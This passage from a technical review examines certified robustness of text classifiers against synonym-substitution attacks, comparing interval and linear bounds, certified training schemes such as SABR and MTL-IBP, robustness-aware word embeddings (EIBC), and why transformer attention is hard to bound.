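If the attacker may make at most δ swaps, let g(i, j) be the lowest total over the first i words with j of them swapped. Then

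g(i, j) = the smaller of

- g(i − 1, j) + the original word's contribution
- g(i − 1, j − 1) + the lowest contribution of any substitute

The lower limit for the whole text is the smallest g(n, j) with j between 0 and δ, where n is the number of words. In the earlier example of a sentence with a score of 5, one swap lowers the score by 2 and nine others lower it by 0.5 each. For three swaps, this calculation gives 5 − 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, the true worst case. The simplex gave −1 and the box −1.5. (Because the contributions simply add up, taking the δ most harmful swaps gives the same answer.)

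For LSTMs and small transformers, IBP does not use the limit on the number of swaps, δ. The simplex of Huang and colleagues needs an affine first layer, and it helps only if that layer combines several words. If the layer handles each word separately, stretching the swaps by a factor of δ gives wider ranges than letting every word change. Xu and colleagues therefore use plain boxes for IBP, and the resulting certificates hold for any number of swaps.

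### Checking ordinary networks

The transformer has one layer with four attention heads, and the LSTM has one bidirectional layer. Both have a hidden size of 64 and process at most 32 tokens of a sentence. Xu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from the transformer's normalisation, which makes the network easier to verify and leaves its clean accuracy about the same. The substitution sets follow the method of Jia and colleagues.

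For normally trained networks, the certified accuracies were:

| Network | Bounds | Clean | 1 swap | 3 swaps | 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IBP | 84.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| LSTM | Forward+Backward | 84.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | IBP | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Transformer | Forward | 82.0 | 60.6 | 40.5 | 35.0 |
| Transformer | Forward+Backward | 82.0 | 65.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 |

For the transformer, IBP can certify almost nothing, but linear bounds prove the same network correct on 65.0% of the sentences for any single swap and on 38.7% for any six. These guarantees don't reduce clean accuracy, because the network was trained normally.

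The true robust accuracy could be much higher. A 32-word sentence with eight substitutes per word has at most 257 variants with one swap or none, so a computer could try them all. Xu and colleagues don't report this check or an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point gap between 82.0% and 65.0% comes from real failures.

Linear bounds don't help the LSTM, probably because they loosen with every word it processes. *STR-Cert* (2024), which certifies networks that read text in images, found a similar contrast. As the permitted change grew, the share of certified images fell more steeply for decoders with LSTMs than for a transformer that predicts all characters in parallel.

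### Training with tighter bounds

Xu and colleagues then trained both networks for up to six swaps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds:

| Network | Bounds in training | Clean | Clean cost | Certified, 1 swap | Certified, 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IBP | 79.8 ± 1.1 | 5.1 | 76.2 ± 1.7 | 76.2 ± 1.7 |
| LSTM | IBP+Backward | 79.4 ± 1.5 | 5.5 | 76.6 ± 1.4 | 76.6 ± 1.4 |
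| Transformer | IBP | 78.4 ± 0.3 | 3.6 | 76.6 ± 0.3 | 76.6 ± 0.3 |
| Transformer | IBP+Backward | 78.5 ± 0.1 | 3.5 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 77.4 ± 0.2 |

The tighter bounds barely change how much certified training lowers clean accuracy. They raise the transformer's certified accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 15 test sentences, which is more than the variation between seeds would explain. The LSTM's gain of 0.4 points is well within that variation.

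Even the 0.8-point gain may come partly from a more precise check rather than from better training. The accuracy of the IBP-trained networks is the same for every number of swaps, which suggests that Xu and colleagues also checked them with IBP. They checked the other networks with linear bounds, which are more precise.

These results are weak evidence that loose bounds cause hardly any of the lost accuracy, because IBP+Backward uses its tighter bounds only early in training. Over the first ten passes through the data, the weight moves gradually from the linear bounds to IBP, and the last 15 passes use IBP alone. Both methods therefore end with the same objective, which lets every word change at once. Because training already allows for every word changing, certified accuracy hardly falls between one swap and six, even though six swaps give the attacker far more variants to choose from.

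A fairer test comes from an alternative schedule that keeps the linear bounds, and the limit on swaps, until the end. Xu and colleagues report it only for training against one swap:

| Network | Bounds at the end of training | Clean | Certified, 1 swap | Certified, 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IBP | 81.3 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| LSTM | Linear | 81.7 | 77.3 | 72.0 |
| Transformer | IBP | 78.5 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
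| Transformer | Linear | 79.2 | 77.0 | 73.9 |

Keeping the linear bounds raised clean accuracy by 0.4 and 0.7 points, but slightly lowered certified accuracy against a single swap, the case it was meant for. The transformer still lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy, even though the attacker could change only one word.

These figures seem to come from single runs, and the differences for the LSTM could be due to chance. Plain IBP ignores the limit on swaps, so training with it should be the same procedure whether the limit is one swap or six. Yet the LSTM trained with plain IBP for one swap had 78.2% certified accuracy, 2 points above the five-seed mean in the previous table. The transformer's results vary much less, so its small gain in clean accuracy is more likely to be real.

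### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Image classifiers show the same pattern in a more extreme form. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained one network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with five kinds of bounds. To score how tight each kind is, they applied it to a normally trained network and measured how much it could certify as the permitted pixel change grew. A higher score means tighter bounds:

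| Bounds | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

CROWN is a backward method like the one described above. CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP to compute the bounds on intermediate layers and keeps using the linear bounds until the end of training, as in the alternative schedule on SST-2.

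Training with hBox gave a lower certified accuracy than training with IBP, even though hBox is always tighter. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method is always tighter than another, the best certified accuracy it can reach is at least as high, because it certifies at least as many inputs on any given network, including the looser method's best one. The optimiser must therefore have failed to find a network that good for hBox.

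One reason is that some tight bounds jump when the weights change only slightly. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, CROWN's lower line is 0 if −l is at least u, and z otherwise. If z ranges from −1 to 0.99, the lower line is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end to 1.01, the lower line becomes z, which falls as low as −1. The gradient describes only the slope on the current side of the jump, so it gives the optimiser no information about the jump itself.

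The bounds from CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox also jump as the weights change. IBP's bounds do not, because they vary continuously with the weights. Other bounds are *sensitive*, meaning that the loss they produce bends sharply as the weights change, so a gradient step that looks helpful may not be. Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tighter methods, but improving one property often made another worse.

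*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the problem by smoothing the loss, but *CTBENCH* describes interval bounds as still the most effective for training.

Poor training settings can exaggerate the difference between methods. On CIFAR-10, at the larger of the two pixel perturbation sizes usually tested, Xu and colleagues raised a seven-layer network's clean accuracy from 42.1% to 46.3% and its certified accuracy from 30.4% to 33.4% by replacing IBP with IBP+Backward. But when Kaulen and colleagues tuned plain IBP on a similar network, it reached 52.6% and 35.1%, higher than either method in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

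For the smaller pixel change, the tighter bounds kept an advantage after tuning. CROWN-IBP reached 76.3% clean and 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for plain IBP. Kaulen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy benefits from ending training with more weight on the linear bounds when the change is small, and with almost no weight on them when it is large. On SST-2, Xu and colleagues tried only the two extremes, so an intermediate weight might have done better.

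### How IBP training changes the network

Tighter bounds also improve little on IBP when the network was trained with IBP. Mao and colleagues show why by tracking their measure of tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact, throughout training.

When training starts, the weights are random, so an input's positive and negative effects on an output through different hidden values mostly cancel, but IBP adds their magnitudes. For two affine layers with 500 hidden values between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, which means IBP's box is roughly 18 times too wide. Tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width and falls exponentially with depth.

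IBP training reverses this. Mao and colleagues prove that the part of the loss from the boxes pushes tightness up in networks of affine layers, under some conditions on the weights. In their image networks, tightness rose as high as 0.98 when the permitted change was large. Linear bounds can improve little on IBP in such a network, because IBP is already almost exact.

Training can also narrow the boxes by shrinking the weights. But in a ReLU network without biases, halving every weight in a layer halves both the width of the output box and the correct class's margin over the other classes, so it certifies no new inputs. To certify more inputs, training has to weaken the paths through which the attacker can change the output, or give those paths matching signs. Weakening a path also reduces what ordinary inputs can contribute through it, and matching signs limit what the network can compute.

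In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the tighter networks had lower clean accuracy. For the smaller pixel change, IBP training had a tightness of 0.80. COLT, which trains without interval bounds, had a tightness of only 0.009, but its clean accuracy was 15.4 points higher and its certified accuracy 9.4 points higher. For the larger change, COLT still had higher clean accuracy (51.7% against 42.2%) but lower certified accuracy (26.7% against 31.0%). Very tight networks are therefore unnecessary for small changes but seem to help for larger ones.

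This may explain the results on SST-2. A better verifier helps an ordinary transformer greatly because its interval bounds are loose. Certified training makes a transformer easy to bound but lowers its accuracy, and a better verifier can't restore that accuracy. However, the theory covers affine and ReLU networks, while attention also multiplies uncertain values together. No one seems to have measured tightness in a certified text model.

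### Mixing attacks with bounds

If the constraint on the network is what lowers accuracy, loosening that constraint during training should help more than tightening the bounds. The leading methods for images do this by giving up the guarantee during training, then using a stronger verifier to certify the trained network.

SABR first searches for a harmful point in the permitted region and then runs IBP on a small box around it. If the permitted change is ε, the small box has radius λε, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The search moves the centre inwards if necessary, so that the small box stays inside the permitted region. With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and with λ = 0 it is adversarial training. MTL-IBP uses the full box but mixes two losses:

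(1 − α) × loss on the attacked input + α × IBP's worst-case loss

TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and a search to the rest, so IBP's overestimate and the search's underestimate partly cancel. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), SABR and MTL-IBP behave very similarly even though they are constructed differently.

CTBENCH compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a single seven-layer architecture, which had 91.3% clean accuracy after normal training. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned four of the methods more thoroughly. Each cell gives clean and then certified accuracy, and the Kaulen columns show the settings they chose for comparison with CTBENCH:

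| Training | Small change, CTBENCH | Small change, Kaulen | Larger change, CTBENCH | Larger change, Kaulen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 | – | 50.0 / 35.3 | – |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

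Much of IBP's accuracy loss for the small change is avoidable. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP loses 12.5 points of clean accuracy, compared with 23.8 for IBP, and its certified accuracy is 8.4 points higher. Another SABR network from Kaulen and colleagues reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy.

For the larger change, certified accuracy is about 35% with every method, and the newer methods improve clean accuracy by only a few points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress for this larger change has stalled.

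All these figures are somewhat too high because both comparisons used the test images to choose settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images, every method had a worse trade-off at the small change.

The looser training also makes the final check much harder. Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with its original settings for the small change, and linear bounds certified only 50.1% of the images. The original experiment reached 63.2% with a complete verifier, which splits a problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image, and checking their selected SABR networks for the small change took 1,585 hours. With a 100-second limit, checking took 227 hours and led to the same trade-offs.

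A more recent method, AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, changes the adversarial half of the mixture. It first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a second network of the same architecture to give an attacked image the same class probabilities the teacher gives the original image. An IBP term keeps the second network easy to certify. The paper proves that matching the teacher in this way is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of hard labels. In a common setup, AD-CERT gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching the teacher's internal features.

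### Whether these methods carry over to text

No published experiment seems to have used SABR, MTL-IBP or AD-CERT against synonym substitution. The most similar method, from Zhang and colleagues, computes interval bounds for only some of the permitted changes. When it searches the other changes for harmful variants instead of trying them all, its loss can be above or below the true worst-case loss, as in SABR.

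The clean accuracy it recovered on SST-2 with letter changes agrees with the image results for small changes. But robust accuracy on AG News hardly differed, so the benefit may depend on the task.

MTL-IBP would be simple to adapt. Jia and colleagues already add IBP's worst-case loss to the loss on the original text, so one would only have to compute the latter on text attacked with HotFlip or ASCC. SABR needs more care because a small box around one harmful substitute may contain no other permitted word, in which case training would cover points near that substitute but no other complete swap.

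Checking the trained network would be the harder part. IBP alone would probably certify very little, and the image results suggest that linear bounds would also fail to certify many robust texts. On SST-2 with at most three swaps, however, a computer can run a small network on every variant of a text. That would measure exactly how much accuracy the looser training recovers, without a complete verifier for LSTMs or attention.

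## Fixed word vectors as a source of loose bounds

On SST-2, tighter bounds inside the network changed clean accuracy by less than a point. But some of the looseness comes from the input, where IBP computes a box around the vectors of a word and its substitutes. In each coordinate, the box is as wide as the largest difference between those vectors, so the choice of word vectors determines how much uncertainty enters the network.

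In the toy example, the word (1, 0) and its substitute (0, 1) both have a score x + y of 1, but the certificate fails because the score ranges from 0 to 2 over the unit square around them. Suppose the network first maps each vector (x, y) to (x + y, x − y) and applies ReLU. The word becomes (1, 1), and the substitute becomes (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Both new vectors have 1 as their first coordinate, so the box around them has no width in that direction. If the rest of the network uses the first coordinate as the score, the score is exactly 1 across the box and the certificate succeeds.

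IBP has to apply the mapping before it draws the box. If it draws the box first, it starts from the whole unit square, computes a range of 0 to 2 for x + y, and fails as before.

Moving the two vectors closer together also works. If the substitute had the vector (0.6, 0.4), the box would run from 0.6 to 1 in x and from 0 to 0.4 in y. The score would range from 0.6 to 1.4, so it would always be above the threshold of 0.5, without any mapping.

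### A learned layer before the box

Jia and colleagues used the mapping approach. Their networks keep the GloVe vectors fixed but pass each one through a learned linear layer and ReLU before IBP computes the box. This takes little computation because the layer handles each word separately. It processes the original word and its substitutes, at most nine vectors, and the box spans the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. This becomes impractical once a layer combines several words, because there are too many combinations of substitutes to check.

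To test how much the layer matters, they trained the IMDB CNN without it, and also with the layer but with the box drawn around the original GloVe vectors. Neither version exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set, compared with 72.5% for the usual version. A network that always answers "positive" would have about 50% certified accuracy, so the two altered versions had learned almost nothing that IBP could certify.

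The version with the early box can compute the same functions as the usual network and differs only in its bounds, yet it loses about 20 points. This is direct evidence that loose bounds at the input can badly hurt certified training, although the clean accuracy of the altered networks is unknown.

Jia and colleagues also checked whether training made the boxes narrower. For each word with substitutes, they divided the box's width in each coordinate by how much that coordinate varies across the vocabulary, then averaged the results. Without this division, a network could appear to improve just by shrinking every vector. The learned layer's box was narrower than the GloVe box for 78.2% of these words after certified training and 54.5% after normal training.

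Average width is only a rough guide, because a box can be wide in coordinates that don't affect the network's output, as in the toy example. But the difference between 78.2% and 54.5% suggests that certified training adapts the layer to the boxes.

A single layer has a limited ability to bring synonyms closer together because it applies the same transformation to every word. Suppose the vectors of "film" and "movie" differ by the same amount and in the same direction as those of "good" and "bad". The linear part of the layer can't remove the first difference without also removing the second. ReLU can sometimes separate the two cases, but it would have to do so for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Changing the word vectors avoids this restriction because each one can be changed separately.

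### Vectors with synonyms closer together

Huang and colleagues use a simplex that multiplies the difference between a word and its substitute by the number of permitted swaps, so a large distance between synonyms loosens the bounds even more when the attacker can make three swaps. They repeated their SST-2 experiments after replacing the GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together.

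The share of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2 points. The largest gain was for the normally trained network with one permitted swap, so it required no certified training. The network with certified training also improved, both on this measure and in robust accuracy measured by trying every variant. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

Robust accuracy also rose, so tighter bounds were not the only benefit. Swapping two synonyms changes the network's output less when their vectors are similar. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from tighter bounds and how much from actual robustness.

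The choice of synonyms may also have favoured the new vectors. The attacker's substitutes came from the paraphrase database PPDB. Counter-fitting used word pairs from PPDB and WordNet, so it had probably pulled together many of the pairs that the attacker could swap.

### Training the vectors to give small boxes

Counter-fitting brings synonyms closer but doesn't directly minimise the size of their box. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, introduced a loss that does, called Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC). For a word with vector w and substitutes with vectors s, it first measures

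width(w) = Σ_j max_s |w_j − s_j|

This takes the largest difference in each coordinate j and adds these up. The full loss for the word is

width(w) + α − average of min(distance(w, r), α)

where the average is over randomly chosen words r, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates. The first term pulls substitutes together. The rest pushes random words away until they are a distance α from the word, after which moving them further brings no benefit.

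For example, take a word at (0, 0) with substitutes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each substitute is 1 away, but the width is 2 because the box extends by 1 in both coordinates. If α is 10 and the only random word is 4 away, the loss is 2 + 10 − 4 = 8. Moving the random word to a distance of 10 would reduce the loss to 2.

Without the push, chains of synonyms would draw unrelated words together, and merging the linked words completely would put "good" and "bad" in one class. FTML, the adversarial defence that inspired EIBC, also combines a pull and a push, but it uses distances between pairs of words instead of the width of the whole box.

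Wang and colleagues use a theorem to justify pulling the vectors of a word and its substitutes together. In a fixed network, the width of the output range is at most a constant times the largest difference between a word's vector and those of its substitutes. The proof tracks the widths layer by layer. An affine layer multiplies them by |W|, and an activation function multiplies them by at most its steepest slope.

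However, the constant depends on the network's weights, which training can change. Halving every word vector and doubling the first layer's weights halves the distance between synonyms but leaves the network's predictions and bounds unchanged. The distance between synonyms therefore matters only relative to the distances between other words. The push term adds this comparison to the loss by setting a distance that other words should reach.

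The choice of distance strongly affects certified accuracy. On IMDB, EIBC combined with certified training reached 84.78% certified accuracy with the sum of absolute differences, 81.47% with Euclidean distance, and 60.60% with the largest difference in any coordinate. The last figure is about 16 points lower than certified training achieved without EIBC.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to constraining only one coordinate at a time. Their use of α = 10 in all experiments may also have contributed. By the first measure, two vectors of 300 numbers are 10 apart if they differ by 0.033 in every coordinate. By the last measure, they must differ by 10 in at least one coordinate, which requires pushing them much further apart.

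### Certified results

Wang and colleagues used a *TextCNN*, a convolutional network with separate filters for windows of two, three and four words. In one test of EIBC, they trained the vectors with the EIBC loss for 20 passes through the data, froze them, and then trained the network normally for one pass. In the other, they trained the vectors with EIBC while training the network with IBP, for half as many passes as their certified training without EIBC.

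They also compared these networks with two methods for the pretrained language model BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, which calls its method CISS, use randomized smoothing, so their guarantees are probabilistic. The table gives certified accuracy on IMDB, the short reviews in YELP, and SST-2:

| Method | Network | IMDB | YELP | SST-2 |
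|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | TextCNN | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC + normal training | TextCNN | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| EIBC + certified training | TextCNN | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |
| SAFER | BERT | 69.20 | 80.63 | – |
| CISS | BERT | 75.25 | 90.47 | – |

Adding EIBC to certified training raised certified accuracy by 8.1 points on IMDB, 4.9 on YELP and 7.8 on SST-2. Each figure is the median of five runs.

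EIBC's result with normal training shows most clearly how much the word vectors matter. The normally trained CNN of Jia and colleagues had 0.1% certified accuracy on IMDB. With EIBC vectors, a network reached 72.37% after one pass of normal training, even though the network itself never trained against IBP's bounds. Further normal training lowered the certified accuracy, presumably because nothing stopped the later layers from amplifying the small remaining differences between synonyms.

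Accuracy under attack rose as well. On 1,000 IMDB reviews attacked with the genetic search, accuracy was 74.9% with certified training alone, 77.1% with EIBC and normal training, and 86.1% with EIBC and certified training. (The 74.9% is slightly below the certified accuracy in the table, which would be impossible on the same reviews, but sampling error can explain the difference.) EIBC therefore led to a network that gets more reviews right under attack, in addition to certifying predictions that were already robust.

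In the image results, certified training loses less accuracy when the permitted pixel change is small. Bringing synonyms closer together may help for the same reason, since the network then has to tolerate smaller input changes. The gain may also come simply from training the word vectors, which the comparison network keeps fixed. Wang and colleagues report no network whose vectors are trained on IBP's worst-case loss without EIBC, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from EIBC's particular loss.

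The SST-2 gain also starts from a low baseline. Xu and colleagues had already certified about 76% to 77% of the test sentences for their LSTM and small transformer, about the same share as for the TextCNN with EIBC. The comparison is inexact, because Wang and colleagues tested on the development set of 872 sentences and the substitution sets may differ. But it suggests that certified training on SST-2 can do better than 69.15% without EIBC.

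### Higher clean accuracy

The table lists only certified accuracies, but clean accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy on the same texts. The EIBC network's clean accuracy on IMDB is therefore at least 84.78%, above the 81% clean accuracy of the CNN that Jia and colleagues certified. On the 1,000 reviews used for the attack, it is at least 86.1%.

Normally trained CNNs score about 89% to 90% on IMDB. If the normally trained TextCNN does too, certified training reduces clean accuracy by at most about 5 points, compared with 8 in 2019. The result under attack suggests a loss of 3 or 4 points, with a standard error of about 1 point from sampling alone.

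By the end of this network's training, all the weight was on the worst-case loss, which favours certified accuracy, whereas Jia and colleagues kept a fifth of the weight on the normal loss. Putting some weight back on the normal loss might raise clean accuracy further but lower certified accuracy somewhat.

The separation parameter α also controls the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied it for EIBC with normal training on IMDB. When α is low, all words stay close together, so the network has trouble telling them apart. Clean accuracy is then low and close to certified accuracy, and it drops sharply as α approaches zero. Raising α separates the words and improves clean accuracy, but eventually the synonyms' boxes grow and certified accuracy falls.

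The vectors in this experiment are trained only on word lists, not on sentiment labels, so the loss can't reflect that separating "worst" from "toughest" matters more for film reviews than separating "film" from "movie". Letting the labels influence which synonyms stay apart might preserve more accuracy, though the attacker could then exploit the remaining differences.

### Vocabulary and network size

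The experiments with EIBC also use a different vocabulary from the 2019 experiments. Jia and colleagues delete every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, whereas Wang and colleagues keep all words with a GloVe vector, because the earlier rule would leave some short YELP texts with no words.

They also use a larger network than Jia and colleagues, whose CNN has one filter width and half as many hidden units. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of both changes on IMDB:

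| Network and vocabulary | Certified training | EIBC + normal | EIBC + certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN, counter-fitted words only | 76.16 | 69.54 | 82.40 |
| TextCNN, all GloVe words | 76.73 | 72.37 | 84.78 |
| Smaller CNN, all GloVe words | 76.00 | 72.22 | 84.40 |

Keeping the extra words raises certified accuracy by 2.4 points for the best method but by only 0.6 points for plain certified training. This may be because a word without substitutes has a box of zero width, so the EIBC loss only pushes it away from other words, which could make it especially easy for the network to use.

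With only the counter-fitted words, EIBC's gain over certified training falls from 8.1 to 6.2 points. The network can still rely on words that an attacker can't change, since 24,389 of the 50,000 words in this vocabulary have no substitutes. EIBC's clean accuracy is still guaranteed to be at least 82.40%, which is higher than the 2019 network's 81%, though by a much smaller margin.

Network size makes little difference. The TextCNN scores 0.7 points higher than the smaller CNN with certified training alone, and 0.4 points higher when both also use EIBC. This agrees with the earlier finding that deeper and wider networks did not fix the poor fit on IMDB. Adding EIBC to the smaller CNN gains 8.4 points, more than twenty times the gain from then switching to the TextCNN.

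### Why one method has five different scores

Jia and colleagues reported 74.2% certified accuracy for their CNN on IMDB, but later papers list quite different figures for the same method:

| Where the figure appears | Test conditions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 1,000 reviews, with language-model filter | 74.2 |
| *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* | No filter | 68.60 |
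| Wang and colleagues, original method | Filter not mentioned | 67.83 |
| Wang and colleagues, own version on the same CNN | Filter not mentioned | 76.00 |
| Ye and colleagues | Different synonym lists | 79.74 |

The drop from 74.2% to about 68% most likely occurs because the CISS experiments explicitly leave out the language-model filter that Jia and colleagues apply when testing. Both use the same table of substitutes, so without the filter each certificate has to cover more swaps.

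An earlier attack supports this explanation. When Dong and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same 2019 CNN with PWWS and no filter, its accuracy fell to 69.5%. Certified accuracy without the filter can't be higher than this on the same reviews, and 68.60% and 67.83% are just below it. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 6 points, which is more than four times the standard error for 1,000 reviews.

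In the CISS experiments, the 2019 method kept 74.80% accuracy under the attack version of ASCC, 6.2 points above its certified accuracy. But Jia and colleagues found a gap of only 0.8 points between attack and certified accuracy. ASCC may have missed failures that PWWS would find, because it searches between the word vectors and then converts the result to real words.

Wang and colleagues don't explain their 67.83%. They probably ran the original code for the 2019 method themselves, because they also list its results on YELP and SST-2, which Jia and colleagues never tested. They describe the same substitutes as the CISS experiments, with no mention of a filter, and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 between neighbours. For vectors of length 1, this allows a distance of up to 0.63, compared with the limit of 0.5 in the original attack. If the substitute lists were longer as a result, this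 would also have lowered the score.

Their own version of certified training scored 76.00% on the same CNN, 8.2 points above the 67.83%. It uses a larger vocabulary, ends training with all the weight on the worst-case loss, and gradually lowers the learning rate instead of stopping early. The larger vocabulary added only 0.6 points for the TextCNN, so most of the 8.2 points probably come from better training.

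Certified accuracy on this CNN rises by 16.6 points in total, from 67.83% to 84.40%. Nearly half of the gain comes from running the old method differently, and the rest comes from EIBC. This supports Jia and colleagues' suspicion that poor optimisation held their networks back, and it means that the whole improvement should not be credited to word vectors.

The score also depends strongly on the synonym lists. Ye and colleagues got 79.74% when they retrained the 2019 method with lists based on vectors that had been adjusted further after counter-fitting. That is 11 points above the unfiltered score with the original lists, though their training may also have differed.

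### Substitutes that training left out

All these certificates assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. Wang and colleagues tested training on only part of it. For each word, they randomly chose between 10% and 70% of its substitutes for training, rounding up, and certified the network against the full list. A word with eight substitutes had between one and six in training.

On IMDB and SST-2, the certified accuracy of plain certified training fell quickly as the share of known substitutes shrank. EIBC with normal training was much more stable, and EIBC with certified training scored highest in most cases.

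Shared synonyms can explain this stability. If training pulls both "film" and "picture" towards "movie", "film" and "picture" also become closer to each other, even if they are never paired in training. This does not happen with fixed GloVe vectors.

Many synonym pairs appear in both words' lists, which makes the test easier. If each list keeps half its substitutes, such a pair has only a one-in-four chance of being left out of both. EIBC can therefore learn many supposedly unseen pairs from the other word's list. The certificates still need the complete list at test time, so they don't protect against substitutes missing from it.

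### Later work on word vectors

No work from 2024 to 2026 seems to report higher certified accuracy on IMDB or SST-2 from retraining word vectors for IBP. Researchers have instead moved towards randomized smoothing and limits on the network's derivatives.

Ye, Yin and colleagues, in *UniT*, another paper from 2023, use the distances between BERT's word vectors directly in the certificate. If d_i is the distance from word i to its farthest substitute, no permitted text can be further from the original than

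√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²)

The prediction is certified if this total is within the radius that randomized smoothing guarantees. With 100 words and a distance of 0.5 for each, the total is 5. Halving every distance would reduce it to 2.5. Closer synonyms could therefore also help here, if the network can still tell other words apart under the same amount of noise. The calculation does not need interval bounds, and Ye and colleagues identify CISS's reliance on them as a weakness.

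*Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also relies on synonyms having similar vectors. Its method, Text-RS, treats a word swap as a small continuous shift and approximates it with random noise, which makes training faster than searching through actual substitutes would.

The derivative limits in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and *S-GBT* multiply the network's sensitivity by the size of each shift in the word vectors. These methods train the network to be less sensitive, while EIBC makes the shifts smaller, so the two approaches could be combined. Both papers use attacks rather than proofs to measure what they call certified robust accuracy, so their figures, such as the 90.7% in *S-GBT* on Yahoo! Answers, can't be compared with EIBC's 84.78%.

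## Pretrained language models and why they are hard to certify

The clean cost compares a certified network with the same network after normal training. But someone who doesn't need a certificate would have little reason to choose a small CNN, because they could fine-tune a pretrained language model such as BERT, which has 12 transformer layers and was trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. No one seems to have certified BERT against synonym swaps with interval-based training, so a user who wants that kind of certificate also gives up the accuracy BERT would have added.

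### The accuracy lost by using a small network

The table splits the total loss of clean accuracy into two parts. The small networks are a CNN for IMDB and SST-2, and a bag-of-words network for SNLI.

| Dataset | BERT | Small network, normal | Small network, certified | Lost by leaving BERT | Lost in certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.1 | 89.7 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 9.0 | 3.1 |
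| SNLI | 90.5 | 83 | 79 | 7.5 | 4 |

The IMDB figures come from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. The SST-2 and SNLI rows each combine results from two papers, so differences of about a point mean little. The certified SST-2 network had to withstand only three word substitutions.

On IMDB, most of the accuracy loss comes from certified training, while on SST-2 and SNLI, most of it comes from using a small network. Text length probably explains both. A long review tends to repeat the writer's opinion, so a network that mostly weighs positive and negative words does nearly as well as BERT, but an attacker can also change many words. The correct label for a single sentence may depend on one negation, which BERT handles better, and the attacker has fewer words to change.

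With a newer language model in place of BERT, the loss from using a small network would probably be larger.

### How intervals grow in a transformer

Attention is the part of a transformer in which each word's vector takes in information from the others. From the vector of word i, three affine layers compute a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The network then computes

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

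weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) v_j

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The middle step, *softmax*, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Attention multiplies uncertain values by each other, rather than by fixed weights as an affine layer does, because a swap can change both the query and the key. The smallest and largest products of two bounded values occur where both are at a limit, so IBP multiplies each limit of one value by each limit of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products. If q and k both run from −1 to 1, the four products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so the range is −1 to 1.

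This rule is exact for two numbers that vary independently, but a word's query and key come from the same vector. If both equal x, and x ranges from −1 to 1, their product x² is never negative, yet the rule gives a lower limit of −1.

The score is the sum of such products, divided by a scaling factor. With 64 coordinates and each product between −1 and 1, the sum ranges from −64 to 64, and dividing by √64 gives a range of −8 to 8. The score reaches either end only if all 64 products are at the same limit at once, which may not happen for any actual choice of words.

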